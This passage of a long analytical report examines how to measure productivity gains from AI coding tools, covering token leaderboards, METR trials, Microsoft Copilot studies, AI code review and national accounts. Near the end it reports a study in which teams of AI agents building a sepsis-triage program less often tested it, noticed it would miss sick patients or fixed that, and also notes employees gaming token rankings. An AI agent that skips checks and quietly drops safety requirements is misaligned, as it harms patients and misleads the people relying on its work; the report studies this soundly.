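An app store could run an experiment to test whether new apps go unused because they get too little attention or because they are worse. It would pick new apps at random, feature them prominently for a week and record how many of the people who installed them were still using them a month later. If people kept these apps about as often as they kept apps from 2024, lack of attention was the main problem. If they deleted them sooner, the new apps were worse. Google's recent changes might provide a less controlled test. It has added a conversational search called Ask Play and now suggests apps inside its Gemini assistant (Google, 2026). If small apps gain users as a result, some of them were being held back because people couldn't find them.

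Three months may also be too short. An app needs time to spread by word of mouth, and its developer needs several rounds of complaints to improve it. Researchers could follow the same apps for a year or two and compare them with older apps at the same age. Some apps gain users quickly, though. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago, released a scrapbooking app called Stampa in May 2026 after about a week's work, and by July people had downloaded it 20,000 times. His first mobile app, a news reader, got 1,300 downloads, though he had spent seven weeks on it.

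Finally, the measures of use are rough. Apple once reset an app's ratings when its developer released an update. Platform Papers' *Platform design can stifle innovation* reports that the number of new ratings rose when Apple changed this rule. Store policy can therefore affect a rating count independently of use. Google Play reports downloads only in ranges, such as 1,000 to 5,000, and the researchers mostly used the lower end, so an app that grew from 1,100 to 4,900 downloads would seem not to have grown.

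Poor measurement can't easily explain the whole pattern. As measures of use, ratings, Android downloads and Chrome users have different flaws, yet none of them rose with the number of new apps. Sensor Tower's estimates, which use other data, also show little growth.

### Could the new apps suit people better?

Users could benefit even if total use stayed flat, as when Ben changes weather apps. Demirer and colleagues call this the matching channel and say in the main text that their evidence rules it out. They reason that if people were switching to new apps that suited them better, those apps would reach at least a modest audience, but the share of apps with almost no audience rose. They are more cautious in the introduction, where they say only that the evidence does not strongly support better matching.

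The share of new iOS apps with at least ten ratings fell from about 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps may still have risen. Because the share fell by about a third, the number rises if the total number of new apps grows by more than about half.

A rough calculation combines these shares with Sensor Tower's counts and assumes that the share stayed at 14% into 2026.

1. In the first half of 2025, about 280,000 new apps appeared. At 21%, about 59,000 of them reached ten ratings.
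2. In the first half of 2026, about 560,000 appeared. At 14%, about 78,000 reached ten ratings.
3. People therefore had about 20,000 more new apps with some audience to choose from, an increase of a third.

Those 20,000 apps could include many that suit their users better than anything available before. Most of the additional apps went almost unnoticed, though. On the same figures, only about 7% of the additional 280,000 were rated by at least ten people, compared with 21% of the apps that would have appeared anyway.

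Ten ratings is also hard to reach because most people never rate an app. If one user in a hundred does, an app needs about a thousand users to get ten ratings. An app for the parents at one school could be used every day and never get that many. This explanation fits the Chrome figures less well because they count users. Nearly a third of new extensions failed to reach ten users within three months. Some may be tools for a family or an office, but probably not most of them.

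### Most ideas for new features don't work

Much new code adds features to products that already have users. The refund button is not counted as a new app, and its use depends on whether customers want it. Large websites use controlled experiments, often called A/B tests, to measure whether customers want a feature. The site shows the new version to a random half of its visitors and the old version to the rest, then compares what the two groups do.

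Ron Kohavi, Thomas Crook and Roger Longbotham reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that only about a third of well-run experiments meant to improve a particular measure did so. The teams had chosen these ideas because they expected them to work, and had finished enough of the code to test it with users. Most of that code passed every earlier stage but didn't achieve its purpose.

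A team can try more ideas when code takes less work to write. If the garden shop tests 12 ideas a year and a third succeed, its customers get 4 improvements. With an agent, it might test 36 ideas and, at the same success rate, give them 12.

The extra ideas may be worse than the first twelve, since a team normally starts with those it likes best. But people are not very good at ranking ideas. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Stefan Thomke, 2017) describes a Microsoft employee's suggestion for displaying advertising headlines on the search engine Bing. Managers gave it a low priority, so it waited more than six months, although it needed only a few days of work. When an engineer finally tested it, revenue rose by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. If the code had taken ten minutes to write, somebody might have tried the idea the same day.

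A small shop has another limit, which is how many visitors it has. A common rule of thumb for the number of visitors each version needs is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share of visitors who now buy something and d is the smallest change in that share worth detecting. Suppose 5% of the shop's visitors buy something and Ana wants to detect a rise to 5.25%. Then p is 0.05, d is 0.0025 and n is about 122,000, so the test needs about 243,000 visitors. With 20,000 a week, that takes twelve weeks, whether the code took a day or ten minutes. A rise to 6% would need only about 15,000 visitors, less than a week's traffic. The shop can run tests on separate pages at the same time, but it can't learn quickly whether a small improvement works.

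If the shop skips the tests and keeps all 36 features, about 24 of them will have no effect on the measure they were meant to improve, or will make it worse. The shop still has to maintain them, and customers have to look past them to find the refund button. A team gets the full benefit of easy experiments only if it deletes the features that fail. Even a successful test doesn't prove that a feature helps users, since hiding the refund button would probably raise the shop's revenue for a while.

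### Software for one person or one office

The strongest objection to the fifth premise concerns software that its makers never meant to release. Such software appears in no store, and much of it isn't in any public repository. Ana's throwaway script for the unfinished refunds is one example, but a personal tool may stay in use for years. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their store data leave out companies' internal software.

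The earlier reasons for a shrinking gain also apply least here. Suppose the shop's manager wants a page that lists which plants to reorder. She knows what it should do, tests it by using it, and doesn't need to convince anyone to install it. There may be no formal review or release, so writing the code takes up most of the total time, and doing it faster shortens the whole project. If the page saves her ten minutes a week, she would need 120 weeks to recover twenty hours of programming, and she wouldn't have asked for it. If she can build it in two hours with an agent, she recovers that time in twelve weeks.

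Evidence on how much of this software exists is thin, but the numbers are large. In May 2026, Google AI Studio, a free website for building software with Google's models, began producing complete Android apps from written requests. In a post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Google now allows users to build native Android apps*, Google's Logan Kilpatrick wrote that people had created more than 250,000 apps in about the first week, and that probably more than 99% of those people had never built an Android app before. Google reports that the total had reached 1.3 million by around the middle of the year.

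People can install an app made with AI Studio on their own phones, or use Google's tools to share it with a few testers, without listing it publicly. Google Play received about 111,000 submissions from all sources in July, so most of the 1.3 million apps have probably never reached the public store. Judging AI Studio's effect by new store listings would miss nearly all of what people made with it.

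Apple has been less welcoming to apps that let people build software by describing it. It removed or blocked Replit, Vibecode and Anything, according to *App Store Submissions Jump 84%* from the news aggregator Particle.news. Apple's rules forbid apps that run new code after review, because reviewers can't check code that hasn't been written yet. These rules also make it harder to build a personal tool inside an approved app. Some people will instead submit their tools to the store, adding to the count of apps with no ratings, and others will make web pages, which no store records.

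Personal tools have their own problems. The manager may not notice that her reorder page counts returned plants twice, because nobody else reads the code. If five colleagues come to depend on the page and she then leaves, one of them has to maintain code that none of them has read. Going straight from request to use is safest when a mistake would do little harm and the tool's maker is still there to correct it.

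The 1.3 million figure also counts every app people created, whether or not they kept it. Many must have been experiments that their makers opened once. If one in a hundred became a tool that saves its maker ten minutes a week, together they would save about 113,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 68 full-time employees. If one in ten did, they would save the working time of about 680 employees. Either saving would be modest for so many apps. But AI Studio is only one of many tools for making apps, and a single office tool like the shop's stock counter can save as much time as twenty such apps.

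## How to measure the productivity of AI coding

Productivity is output divided by the resources used to produce it, and software teams have no agreed unit for either. A pull request can add a refund button or correct one spelling mistake. Teams may or may not count the hour a colleague spent reading it. Two managers can therefore agree on the facts about a team and still disagree about whether AI has made it more productive.

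### What the common measures record

| Measure | What it records | What inflates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | text that someone or something added or changed | wordy or duplicated code | whether anyone needed the code |
| Share of code written by AI | who or what typed the code | people typing less | how much code there is and how good it is |
| Tokens used | text that models read and wrote | failed attempts, pointless requests | the result |
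| Commits | saved changes | saving more often | whether the change was ever merged |
| Merged pull requests | changes that a project accepted | splitting work up, lighter review | reviewers' time, the value of the change |
| Finished tasks | entries that a team marked as done | smaller tasks | whether anyone wanted the result |
| Releases | numbered versions on offer | smaller, more frequent versions | what each version contains |
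| Failures | outages, reverts and bugs that someone noticed | better monitoring, more deployments | slow or wasteful code that still works |
| Use | downloads, visits or button presses | advertising, a lack of alternatives | how much each use is worth |
| Revenue | what customers paid | price rises, a good season | free software, internal tools, time saved |

The share of code written by AI is especially easy to misread because it doesn't show whether total output has grown. Suppose Ana used to write 400 lines a week. If she now writes 100 and an agent writes 300, AI's share is 75%, but the weekly total hasn't changed. If she still writes 400 and the agent adds 1,200, AI's share is also 75%, but the weekly total has quadrupled.

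Token counts measure the cost of AI coding, not the software it produces. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), a proposed method for estimating what agents cost, cites evidence that the same model's token use can vary by up to 30 times between attempts at the same task. Using more tokens did not reliably make success more likely. An engineer who uses far more tokens than a colleague may therefore have done the same job less efficiently.

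Measures near the bottom of the table are closer to what customers care about, but more things besides coding affect them. For example, the garden shop's revenue rises every spring regardless of what its developers do.

### What happened when companies ranked employees by tokens

A useful measure can become useless once people have a reason to raise it for its own sake. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Fortune, 2026).

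Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald. It also had an internal ranking, Kirorank, that scored employees by their activity on Kiro, its AI development platform. Amazon told employees that their token use would not count in performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching it anyway. Some admitted to 404 Media they had cheated to climb the ranking. One did so after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

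Amazon switched off the ranking on May 29, 2026, officially because it had achieved its purpose of getting people to use AI. According to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that the company had created the ranking with "good intentions" and asked them not to use AI just for the sake of it.

An employee at Meta built a similar ranking that gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". It went offline in April, two days after the press reported on it, according to Fortune (2026). Employees had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at the list price of one of the cheaper Claude Opus models.

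Before a company ranks employees by token use, developers mostly use tokens when they have a job to do, so the count is a rough sign of how much work they give to AI. Once the ranking exists, an employee can move up by having an agent summarise the same files all night. The count keeps rising, but managers can no longer learn much from it.

Amazon replaced its ranking with "normalized deployments", which is harder to fake because it counts only AI-assisted code that reaches production. But someone who solves a problem without AI or by deleting code still gets no credit, and a team can raise its score by deploying changes that nobody needs.

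A target can also do damage without making the count misleading. At the company that ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests, the engineers did not split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. But a larger share of the code was merged without human review, and the target did not cover review.

### METR's trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that people still quote, although the tools it tested are now long out of date. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, as Willison describes, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

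METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting problems that AI could solve in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

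A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose Ana has nine tasks that each take 4 hours by hand and 3.6 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts her time from 56 hours to 34.4, or by 39%. If she keeps the last task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR had other problems. It paid $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

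So the trial is weak evidence about the size of the gain, although METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier. The bias also gets worse as the tools improve, because people become less willing to give them up. Earlier researchers did not have this problem. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied 4,867 developers at three companies that had given autocomplete to a randomly chosen group of them. The developers with autocomplete completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way.

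METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer design that gives everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. In this design, nobody has to work without AI or can withhold a task. But it measures only the difference between two models, on a task with an obvious score and no reviewers, customers or later maintenance.

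### Faster work and more valuable work

Asking people how much AI helps them is much easier than running a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median response was that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

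Both figures may be too high. Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR also looked at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two questions about value. It could examine the published work of two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

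Even people who estimate perfectly how long their work takes can work three times as fast without producing three times as much value. METR (2026) describes an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and preparing pull requests. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to produce four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now produces four of each.

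- The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a gain of 67%.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 200%.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from about 1.8 to 4, a gain of 124%.

The 200% gain correctly measures speed, but it includes work that the engineer would never have done by hand. For example, AI makes it easy to build an interactive chart that the project doesn't need and that would have taken days before. The 67% gain leaves out the benefit of taking on new work. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the true gain in value lies between the two, and the range widens as AI improves more at some tasks than at others.

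### Microsoft's comparison of engineers with themselves

Researchers can also compare weeks when people used AI a lot with weeks when they did not, without taking the tools away from anyone. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. The study counted each engineer's requests to Copilot, the suggestions Copilot made and the suggestions the engineer accepted.

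| Interactions with Copilot in a week | Share of weeks | Pull requests compared with a week of no use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | – |
| 1–41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42–164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

The researchers compared each engineer only with the same person in other weeks, so lasting differences between people cannot explain the result. For example, if Ana is faster than Ben and also likes Copilot more, that has no effect because the two are never compared with each other.

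Differences between one person's weeks are harder to control for. In a busy week, Ana may both use Copilot more and finish more work. The researchers therefore compared weeks with similar amounts of coding and web browsing. They also checked teammates' output, which should rise with an engineer's Copilot use if a deadline were driving both, and found a difference of only 1–2%. Using Microsoft's AI in Word or Excel had almost no relation to pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI is an unlikely explanation. The gain was largest for pull requests that changed seven or more files, so engineers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

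The researchers acknowledge that, even with these checks, they can't rule out easier tasks or bursts of motivation as explanations. For example, Ana might get a clear, well-described feature one week and a vague one the next. The clear one is easier to hand to Copilot and also easier to finish.

The 40.5% figure also applies only to weeks when Microsoft engineers used Copilot heavily, which were fewer than a quarter of the total. If Copilot caused all the differences in the table and the weeks were otherwise alike, the average gain across all weeks would be about 23%. However, comparing weeks with equal coding time leaves out any hours that Copilot saved, so the estimate could be too low.

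This kind of comparison also can't measure how much work one person's output creates for everyone else. Engineers with higher Copilot use reviewed more of their colleagues' work in the same weeks, so they weren't neglecting reviews to produce their own pull requests. But somebody had to read the additional code, and the study doesn't measure how much work that took.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a later Microsoft study of stronger tools, examined the company's introduction of Claude Code and a similar agent from GitHub in early 2026. The researchers used the output of engineers who never tried either tool to predict what the adopters would have done without them. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a margin from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain had not clearly faded after four months. To check the method,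 the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived three months earlier and correctly found no effect.

Those engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is a gain over working with older AI tools. The researchers in both studies work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. Microsoft cites the 40% figure in its advice on measuring productivity, but also warns that developer activity is not the same as productivity.

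### One team before and after agents

Suppose the garden shop has five developers who work 2,400 hours a quarter in total, at £50 an hour. They adopt agents at the start of April. The table compares the quarters before and after, using invented numbers.

| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 24,000 | 72,000 |
| Merged pull requests | 120 | 180 |
| Finished features | 24 | 30 |
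| New features in use at the end of the quarter | 20 | 21 |
| Failures | 6 | 9 |
| Hours of writing | 960 | 480 |
| Hours of review | 240 | 480 |
| Hours of release and operation | 360 | 480 |
| Hours of maintenance | 480 | 600 |
| Hours of planning | 360 | 360 |
| AI tools | £0 | £9,000 |
| Servers | £1,200 | £1,500 |

The developers spend half as much time writing code and produce three times as much of it. They spend most of the saved time reviewing the additional pull requests and maintaining the additional features. Their productivity could have risen a lot, risen a little or fallen, depending on how it is calculated.

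| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 24,000 | 72,000 | +200% |
| Features per 100 hours of writing | 2.5 | 6.25 | +150% |
| Features per 100 hours of writing and review | 2.0 | 3.1 | +56% |
| Features per 100 hours of all the team's work | 1.0 | 1.25 | +25% |
| Features per £10,000, including tools and servers | 1.98 | 2.30 | +16% |
| Features in use per £10,000, including tools and servers | 1.65 | 1.61 | −2% |

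Every row covers the same two quarters. The 150% gain helps a manager judge whether agents speed up writing code, but it doesn't justify promising customers two and a half times as many features.

Failures can support either side too. The team had 50% more of them, but still only one for every twenty pull requests.

The 2% loss in the last row depends on the price of the tools. The team spends £600 per developer a month, close to what the company that doubled its pull requests was spending on Claude Code by April 2026. El-Ramly cites a much lower typical figure from Anthropic, $150–250 a month. At about £150 per developer, the loss would become a 3% gain.

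### Software without a price in national statistics

National statistics have a related problem, because firms write much of their software themselves and never sell it. Under the *System of National Accounts 2008*, the international manual for measuring economic output, statisticians value such software at an estimated market price if they can, and otherwise at its cost of production. Software made for one firm, such as a refund button for a garden shop, usually has no market price, so in practice they mostly add up costs such as pay, purchased services and the use of equipment.

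Suppose the button takes twenty hours to build at £50 an hour. The accounts record it as £1,000 of investment. With an agent, the same button takes four hours and £40 of tokens, so the accounts record £240. The button's contribution to measured output falls by 76%, even if more customers use it. If the developers instead spend the full twenty hours working with the agent and build five such features, the accounts record £1,200, which is 20% more investment for five times as much software.

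Statisticians also adjust for changes in prices, and an ideal price index would correct the error by recording that refund buttons had become 76% cheaper. But in-house programs are rarely alike, so statisticians have no list of prices to follow. An index based on programmers' pay would slightly increase the error, because a 3% pay rise would count as an increase in the price of the software. Some statistical offices reduce the error by including the prices of packaged software or allowing for rising productivity, but neither method directly measures how much cheaper an in-house feature has become.

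Statisticians usually estimate the cost from the number of programmers, their pay and the share of their time they spend on new software. The shop's manager isn't a programmer, so the page she built for reordering plants probably wouldn't count. Ana's script for the unfinished refunds wouldn't count either, because software has to be in use for more than a year to qualify as investment.

The benefit can still appear elsewhere in the accounts. If the refund button brings in more customers, the shop's sales rise, and if it saves staff time, the shop's labour productivity rises. But a country's measured software investment could fall while its firms were using more software than ever. This has probably not happened on a large scale so far, because pay is the largest part of the cost and Chen and Stratton's data suggest that firms have mostly kept their programmers.

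### Which measures the evidence favours

*Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent. Most teams can't measure value directly, but they can measure finished work and count all the costs. El-Ramly divides the costs of agents into the models, the people who supervise the agents and the computing that supports them. Nobody has yet tested El-Ramly's formulas on real projects, but the list is useful because it includes costs that a monthly bill for AI tools leaves out.

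Bhati proposes measuring finished work by counting "production-qualified changes", which have passed review, tests, security checks and deployment and then run reliably. This would exclude most of the drafts and experiments that inflate commit counts. The measure is still only a proposal, and a new payment system and a spelling correction would each count as one change. A company could also raise the number by making its checks easier to pass, so it needs to keep the checks constant or report when they change.

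A company that wants to know whether AI caused an improvement can run a trial on its own teams. In Shore's design, a developer estimates how long each task will take before a random draw decides whether she will use AI for it. If tasks without AI take twice as long as she estimated and tasks with AI take 1.5 times as long, AI has cut her time by a quarter. Her estimates can be too optimistic, as long as they are equally optimistic for both kinds of task. Mixing the two kinds over the same months also keeps the company from crediting AI with improvements that came from shorter meetings or clearer requests.

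The main objection is that many developers will not give up AI for half their tasks, as METR found. Shore suggests comparing heavy use of expensive AI with light use of cheap AI, which more people should accept. This measures only the additional benefit of the expensive tools, but that may be more useful to a company deciding how much to spend. The trial also ends when Ana finishes the task, so it measures speed but not how much maintenance the code needs later or whether customers want it.

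How much people use a feature is the closest measure of its value. The shop can count how many customers get a refund through the button and how many still send an email, then estimate how much staff time the button has saved. Revenue is also relevant, but with 20,000 visitors a week, the shop can't reliably detect a single feature's small effect on sales. For internal tools such as the stock counter, the shop has to estimate the hours saved, which people are bad at.

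All measures of use also have the problem that value takes time to appear. Suppose that three months later, customers are using 24 of the April–June features, up from 21, because a few needed time to catch on. If the shop had checked the January–March features at the same age, it would have found 21 in use, up from 20. The 2% loss per pound then becomes a 6% gain. Costs also continue to build up. If each finished feature needs £1,000 of maintenance over its first year, including that cost reduces the gain to 3%.

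Waiting a year would capture more of both, but by then the result would describe old tools, as METR's 2025 trial now does. The shop can partly avoid this by checking each quarter's features after three, six and twelve months and comparing them with older features at the same age. After three months, it would learn whether the newest agents were doing better than the previous ones had at that point, and it would correct the estimate as later results came in.

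## Whether AI can take over the later stages as well

If AI takes over review, release and maintenance as it took over writing code, usable software could start to grow as fast as code does. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between the two may narrow this way. The argument for expecting this has four premises.

1. Each generation of tools reaches later stages.
2. A gain made nearer the end loses less on the way, because fewer human stages follow it.
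3. A stage that needs no people stops limiting output.
4. Better models make fewer mistakes, so people spend less time checking each change.

The small gains in finished software so far are weak evidence that AI can't take over the later stages, because the largest gains would come last. If a feature takes ten hours of human work and AI removes the four hours spent writing code, the team can finish up to 1.67 times as many features. Removing one more hour raises that limit only to 2 times, but when two hours are left, removing one raises it from 5 times to 10.

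### How far the tools have reached

AI tools now reach the pull request stage, and some companies also use AI for later stages. According to LeadDev, OpenAI's team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to manage the model's deployment and diagnose its test results.

The second premise follows from the pass-through formula, as long as people at the remaining stages work as before. Nobody has tested it directly on autonomous agents, the tools that reach furthest into the later stages, because Demirer and colleagues could not measure how these agents affect releases.

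The comparison of interactive tools offers some support. Claude Code's gain in releases was 29%, with a margin of error of roughly 17% to 41%. The gains were about zero for Copilot's interactive agent (−15% to 17%) and Codex (−8% to 9%). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain Claude Code's lead.

Differences among users may explain this, though. Claude Code runs mainly from a command line, and Demirer and colleagues suspect that it attracted more sophisticated programmers. People who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent gained 38%, although they probably did much of their interactive work with the same Copilot agent that brought other users almost no gain. This also suggests that users matter.

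The jump in early Claude Code adopters' commits when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived is better evidence that models matter. Early autocomplete adopters, whose model stayed the same during the months studied, had no such rise. But there is no matching figure for releases, and a stronger model that raised commits while leaving the later stages unchanged would widen the gap between code and usable software.

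### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Of the later stages, code review has the longest public record of AI use. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of changed code in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. AI agents started 56% of the conversations.

More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. Human reviewers also made such comments, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were questions about what the change was for. Such a question can reveal that the author has misunderstood the task, even if the code works.

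When reviewers attached replacement code to a comment, developers adopted 16.6% of the replacements that AI proposed and 56.5% of those that people proposed. Zhong and colleagues also read the replies to 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted. The suggestion was wrong in 29% of cases and unnecessary in 16%. In another 24%, the developer had fixed the code differently, so the AI had probably found a real problem.

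The AI reviewers made up for their low adoption rate with volume. They proposed 88,011 replacements, of which developers adopted about 14,600, while people proposed 25,673, of which about 14,500 were adopted. For defects alone, developers adopted about 5,500 replacements from AI and 330 from people. The defect figures overstate the AI's advantage, because people often describe a defect in words and leave the code's author to write the fix. Even so, developers found thousands of the AI's corrections worth making, though they also received about five unused AI suggestions for every one they adopted.

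Adoption rates don't measure how many bugs AI reviewers miss. Anthropic has tested an automated reviewer on the bugs behind its own past incidents, and The Decoder reports that the reviewer would have caught about a third. Those bugs had all passed the checks in use at the time, so catching a third would be a valuable addition, though the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the code's author. In 94% of the conversations where an AI reviewed AI-written code, the same agent had written it. Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% do. For risky changes, Bhati therefore recommends combining different kinds of evidence, such as tests written by people, security scans and a gradual rollout.

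AI can also help the author respond to a review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a system that turned as many as 31% of reviewers' comments into working code changes.

Some projects already appear to do without human reviewers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61%, only AI review for 23%, and some human participation for 16%. In repositories where the researchers could compare agents with human authors, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. The low overall share of human review therefore seems to depend more on which projects use agents than on how people treat agents' code.

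About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on human ones. The study counts an approval without comments as no review, and it didn't measure the quality of the reviews. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also warns that studies using the same dataset reach different conclusions about whether AI code takes more or less effort to review, depending on which agents and repositories they include.

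Zhong and colleagues had no information about model versions, and their data end just as Claude Opus 4.5 appeared. Current AI reviewers may be considerably better than the ones they studied.

### Teams of agents that check less

A company could give each stage to a different agent: one to write the code, one to test it and one to review it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of agents can be less careful than a single agent using the same model.

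In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would already cost $108,000, or $1,080 per test patient. The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part, and measured how the agents resolved the conflict.

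A more capable model doesn't reliably make a better-behaved team. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

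The researchers had another model read the agents' logs. In the sepsis task, teams less often ran the complete program on real data, less often noticed that it would miss sick patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in that task, but much less of it in the recommender task.

Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned parts. Managers usually want this, but it left no agent looking after the whole project. People do this too. Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 automated emails that no one was assigned to read.

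Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, and have the manager set out the safety requirements in a document. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level. In the recommender task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

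The study suggests that a reviewing agent can't simply take Ben's place, because somebody has to make one agent responsible for the result. Doing that needs no extra people, so this obstacle looks easier to remove than a shortage of senior engineers. The finding doesn't mean that teams write worse code in general. The study covered only Claude models, and a team that caught fewer sepsis cases also spent less money, so the gap partly reflects different priorities.

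### When checking stops being worthwhile

Better models need less checking only if people can safely stop reading some of the changes. Suppose Ben takes twelve minutes to read a pull request, which costs the garden shop £10. His review pays for itself when

p × c × L > £10

where p is the chance of a serious fault, c is the share of such faults he catches, and L is what a fault would cost the shop. If one change in ten has a serious fault and Ben catches half, he should read any change where a fault would cost more than £200. If a better model cuts the rate to one in a hundred, the threshold rises to £2,000. He can stop reading changes to the colour of a button, but a fault in the refund code could easily cost more than that.

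The shop also has to know that the fault rate has fallen, so somebody must keep checking at least a sample. Ben may become less attentive as he finds fewer faults. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* mentions research on declining vigilance and on reviewers who approve changes without really reading them. If Ben then catches a smaller share of the remaining faults, the fault rate will appear lower than it is.

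Total checking time can also grow while each check gets shorter. If a reviewer needs half as long per change but receives three times as many changes, they spend 50% more time on review. This may have happened at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, though not necessarily in those proportions.

### What limits output when nobody does the work

Under the pass-through formula, the gain is limited as long as a later stage needs a fixed amount of human effort, such as deciding what to build. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* places this decision at the top of its scale of engineering tasks, where the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on.

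However, a human decision limits output only if it takes more of people's time as output grows. Instead of approving twenty features one by one, the shop's manager could make one decision and ask agents to halve the number of refund emails. Responsibility doesn't have to take more time either. A restaurant owner is responsible for every meal without cooking or tasting each one, and the shop's owner could be responsible for refunds without having anyone read all the code. Responsibility limits output when a law, an insurer or the owner's own caution requires a person to approve every change.

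Other limits would remain even if agents did all the work. Finding rare faults and testing small improvements would still have to wait until enough customers had used the software, and a shortage of machines can delay merges, as it did at Anthropic. The third premise is too strong because a stage without people can still limit output, although a company can usually buy more machines faster than it can train more reviewers.

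### What AI companies report about their own work

If the gap between AI-generated code and usable software is closing, the change might appear first at AI companies, which have the newest models and a strong incentive to automate the later stages. Most of their figures measure code or AI use. For example, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, from January 2026, counts pull requests, and OpenAI counts tokens. The Next Web describes a poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic.

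| Company | Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 67% more | pull requests merged per engineer per day, as use of Claude Code grew | the size and value of each change |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much | code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | whether the code was needed or reached users |
| Anthropic's research staff, 2026 | about 4 times as much | the median person's own estimate of their output | any outside check |
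| OpenAI, mid-2026 | 99% | the share of an average engineer's output tokens that come from Codex and not ChatGPT | code that people type, and the result |
| OpenAI, reported by LeadDev | over 90% | the estimated share of the Codex app's code that Codex generated | whether the team finished more |

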